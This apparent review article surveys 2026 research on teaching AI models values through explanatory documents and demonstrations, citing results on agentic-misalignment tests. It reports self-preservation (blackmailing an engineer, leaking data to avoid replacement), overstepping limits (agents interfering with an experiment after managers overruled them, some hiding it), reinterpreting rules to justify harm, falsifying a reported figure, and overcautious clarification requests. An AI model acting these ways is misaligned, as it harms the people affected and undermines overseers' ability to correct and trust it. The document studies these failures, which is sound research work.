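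The documents might also have taught the values directly, without changing what the models learned from the cheese examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects in six models. For each value, they calculated

(effect of the documents with cheese examples) − (effect of the documents without them).

If the documents only taught the value directly, this difference would be zero. It was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama it was positive for American values but not for affordability, and for Mistral Nemo the reverse was true. Explanations can therefore change what a model learns from the same examples, but they don't do so reliably in models this small.

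### An agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent and reads in its messages that the company may replace it. It has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The training demonstrations were much simpler, each with one question and one answer. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

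| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned actions | Qwen3-32B, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models. For the models trained with both stages, they measured 3.3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 10.7 percent for Qwen3, which confirms the main result.

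The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Without them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations didn't include written reasoning, and 10 times as many when they did. These figures don't count the documents themselves, which totaled 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). The saving is therefore largest when good demonstrations are expensive to produce and documents are cheap.

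The advantage can disappear with enough data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations with written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions scored close to zero by then, so the test could not show whether the documents still helped.

### Rules, subrules and explanations

A developer writing a spec can add more detailed rules or explain the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

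Subrules and explanations both reduced misaligned actions. Explanations did more to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might argue that its own deletion is the kind of irreversible action a rule is supposed to prevent. With the plain rules, the rate of policy misuse was 20 percent for Qwen2.5 and 6 percent for Qwen3. Subrules lowered these rates to 12 and 2 percent, and explanations lowered them to 2 and 0 percent.

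Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons made much less difference. They taught five rules to three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The first was given no reason, the second was told to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third was taught that the other four rules followed from a rule to favor America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward each version for breaking the rules. All three learned to give harmful answers about equally often, and they nearly always argued that their rule against harm didn't apply.

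The reasons in this experiment were unusual, though. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, a reason that does little to help it decide what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each version only once. Their result is good evidence that a reason doesn't protect a rule from training that rewards breaking it, but weaker evidence about whether reasons help a model apply a rule to new cases.

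### Training close to a known failure

Anthropic's other project started from an agentic misalignment test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would prevent such behavior, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. This model misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

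The researchers began with scenarios very similar to the tests. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced misaligned actions only to 15 percent.

The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction added to the prompt, and removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The new responses reached the same kind of decision but discussed the ethical reasons for it.

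| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to discuss it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and explains that the grid's operators, its executives and possibly regulators should decide. It then suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the larger set of near-test scenarios, with less than 1/28 as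 much data.

The improvement came from more than the change of subject. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, no better than with the plain near-test transcripts. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions instead raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

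Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But rewriting a response can improve it in many ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. In addition, the plain transcripts came from the model itself, which already behaved well in 78 percent of test runs, so it may have had little to learn from its own good responses.

### What this means for training at the boundary

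Near-test training also did not improve results on Anthropic's broader automated audits, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the project by the company. Of the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues audited, the one trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

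These results limit when the advice to train on boundary examples applies. A developer who finds a failure and collects examples close to it may fix only that failure, because the examples fit the narrower rule "behave well in scenarios like this one" just as well as they fit the intended rule. Boundary examples work best when the learner has only a small set of possible rules to choose from, as with the refusal threshold. For a rule as broad as "act ethically under pressure", the developer also needs examples that vary the situation.

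Kutasov and colleagues found such a gap in the training of Claude 4. Its safety examples were almost all ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of them, but kept the harmful requests the same. The tools were never useful for the task, yet reinforcement learning on these conversations reduced misaligned actions faster. If the examples show good behavior both with and without tools, the model is less likely to learn to behave well only when it has none.

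### Explanations as a change in ranking

An explanation may produce these results by changing how the learner ranks the rules that fit its examples. Teaching theory suggests this interpretation, but neither project tested it directly. The cheese preferences fit "prefer affordable things" and "prefer American things" equally well, and on this interpretation the documents led the learner to rank one above the other.

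Including reasons in a demonstration can also give a model more evidence about the intended rule than the action alone, because the model has to reproduce the whole response. "Never blackmail anyone" and "consider everyone your action affects" lead to the same refusal, but only the second leads to a response that discusses the engineer's privacy.

Stories may change the ranking even if they don't demonstrate the right action in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly following its expectations of how AIs in stories behave. Kutasov and colleagues lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. In a separate experiment, models that were first trained on such documents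 kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

A change in ranking shouldn't save a rule that the examples contradict, and the main experiment by Baines and colleagues is consistent with this. They invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples where both rules gave the same answer. In tests where the rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13 percent.

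Choosing the cheapest crew now fit every example, while the charter fit only 98 percent of them. A learner that discards any rule its examples contradict would also have switched to choosing the cheapest crew. But real training data contains mistakes, so a developer would want the learner to follow the explanation even when a few examples contradict it.

The agentic tests showed a more gradual decline. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2 percent of the demonstrations, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6 to 31 percent with the documents, compared with 65 percent without them. With 20 percent reversed, the rate with the documents was 67 percent, as high as before any of this training. Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, but it started at about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in their main result.

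Explanations also helped less with rules that the demonstrations never used. In another experiment, the demonstrations depended on only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without working through any cases. This is a hard test for teaching with reasons, because many of the charter's clauses are tie-breaking rules that a model couldn't derive from a general value.

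### Reciting a principle without following it

A model can learn to state a principle that doesn't guide its actions. The two charter-trained dispatchers endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but one of them usually chose the cheapest crew. After reinforcement learning, a related model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar gap in an attempt to adapt both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Claude models also give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5.

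In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how often models act against their own judgment. In one scenario, a hospital administrator will lose a bonus, and perhaps her job, if she reports the true average waiting time of 38 minutes instead of 29. OLMo-3-7B judged that she should report the true figure, but when it had to act as the administrator, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five scenarios, its usual action contradicted its judgment.

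The gap seems to depend on how developers train the model after pretraining. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the gap, but Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same pretrained model, had no detectable one. Asking a model to reason about the stakes before acting brought its choices closer to its judgment. But when following a written rule would harm someone, reasoning moved OLMo-3 toward the rule. Written reasoning can therefore make a model more consistent without making it better at recognizing an exception.

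A model can also apply a principle too widely. Google DeepMind's team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and Gemini began doing so even for "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but too many of them were cases where asking was right. The team suspects that "if X then Y" turns into "always do Y" when most of the examples contain X, as happens when a model is trained only on refusals. The team's best results came from a document that also explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh it against others, though the team didn't test the effect of these explanations separately.

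### Replications and worn-out tests

Google DeepMind's project is the closest thing to an independent replication of the advice method. Fine-tuning on advice improved Gemini's results on all four tests of behavior in unfamiliar situations, including one for agentic misalignment. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities.

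OpenAI had less success with documents describing fictional scenarios in which AIs choose a good action. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on these documents. The training improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but on tests where it acted as an agent, its average result was no different from that of a model trained without the documents. The researchers deliberately added no safety demonstrations afterwards, so they didn't test the combination of documents and demonstrations that worked best for Li and colleagues.

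OpenAI also says such documents might make models better at recognizing tests. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader raised the related objection that a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a role to play. A co-author replied that the method normally comes before a model acquires an identity, but acknowledged that the agentic tests had used models that already had one.

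The original tests no longer distinguish between current models. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to Anthropic's May 2026 report scored perfectly on the blackmail test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that four models from three companies refused to take the harmful actions in the published scenarios, and suggests that developers' training now covers these long-public scenarios. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about a newer model. The comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4 aren't affected, because Anthropic had finished pretraining it before publishing the tests.

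Newer scenarios still produce failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes a scenario in which managers have overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 of 20, though both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would cause such failures, so these rates don't show how often they would happen in ordinary use. The agents were acting on an ethical concern, so a model that has learned to reason about ethics may also need to learn when its reasons don't entitle it to act.

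Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome of *Teaching Claude Why*. It trained the models, designed the audits and used Claude to write the training data. It acknowledges that its audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic actions on its own. Li and colleagues released models and much of their data, so Baines and colleagues could check the midtraining results. But Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct the training code and the reversed demonstrations, which may explain part of the disagreement about how well the method withstands conflicting examples.
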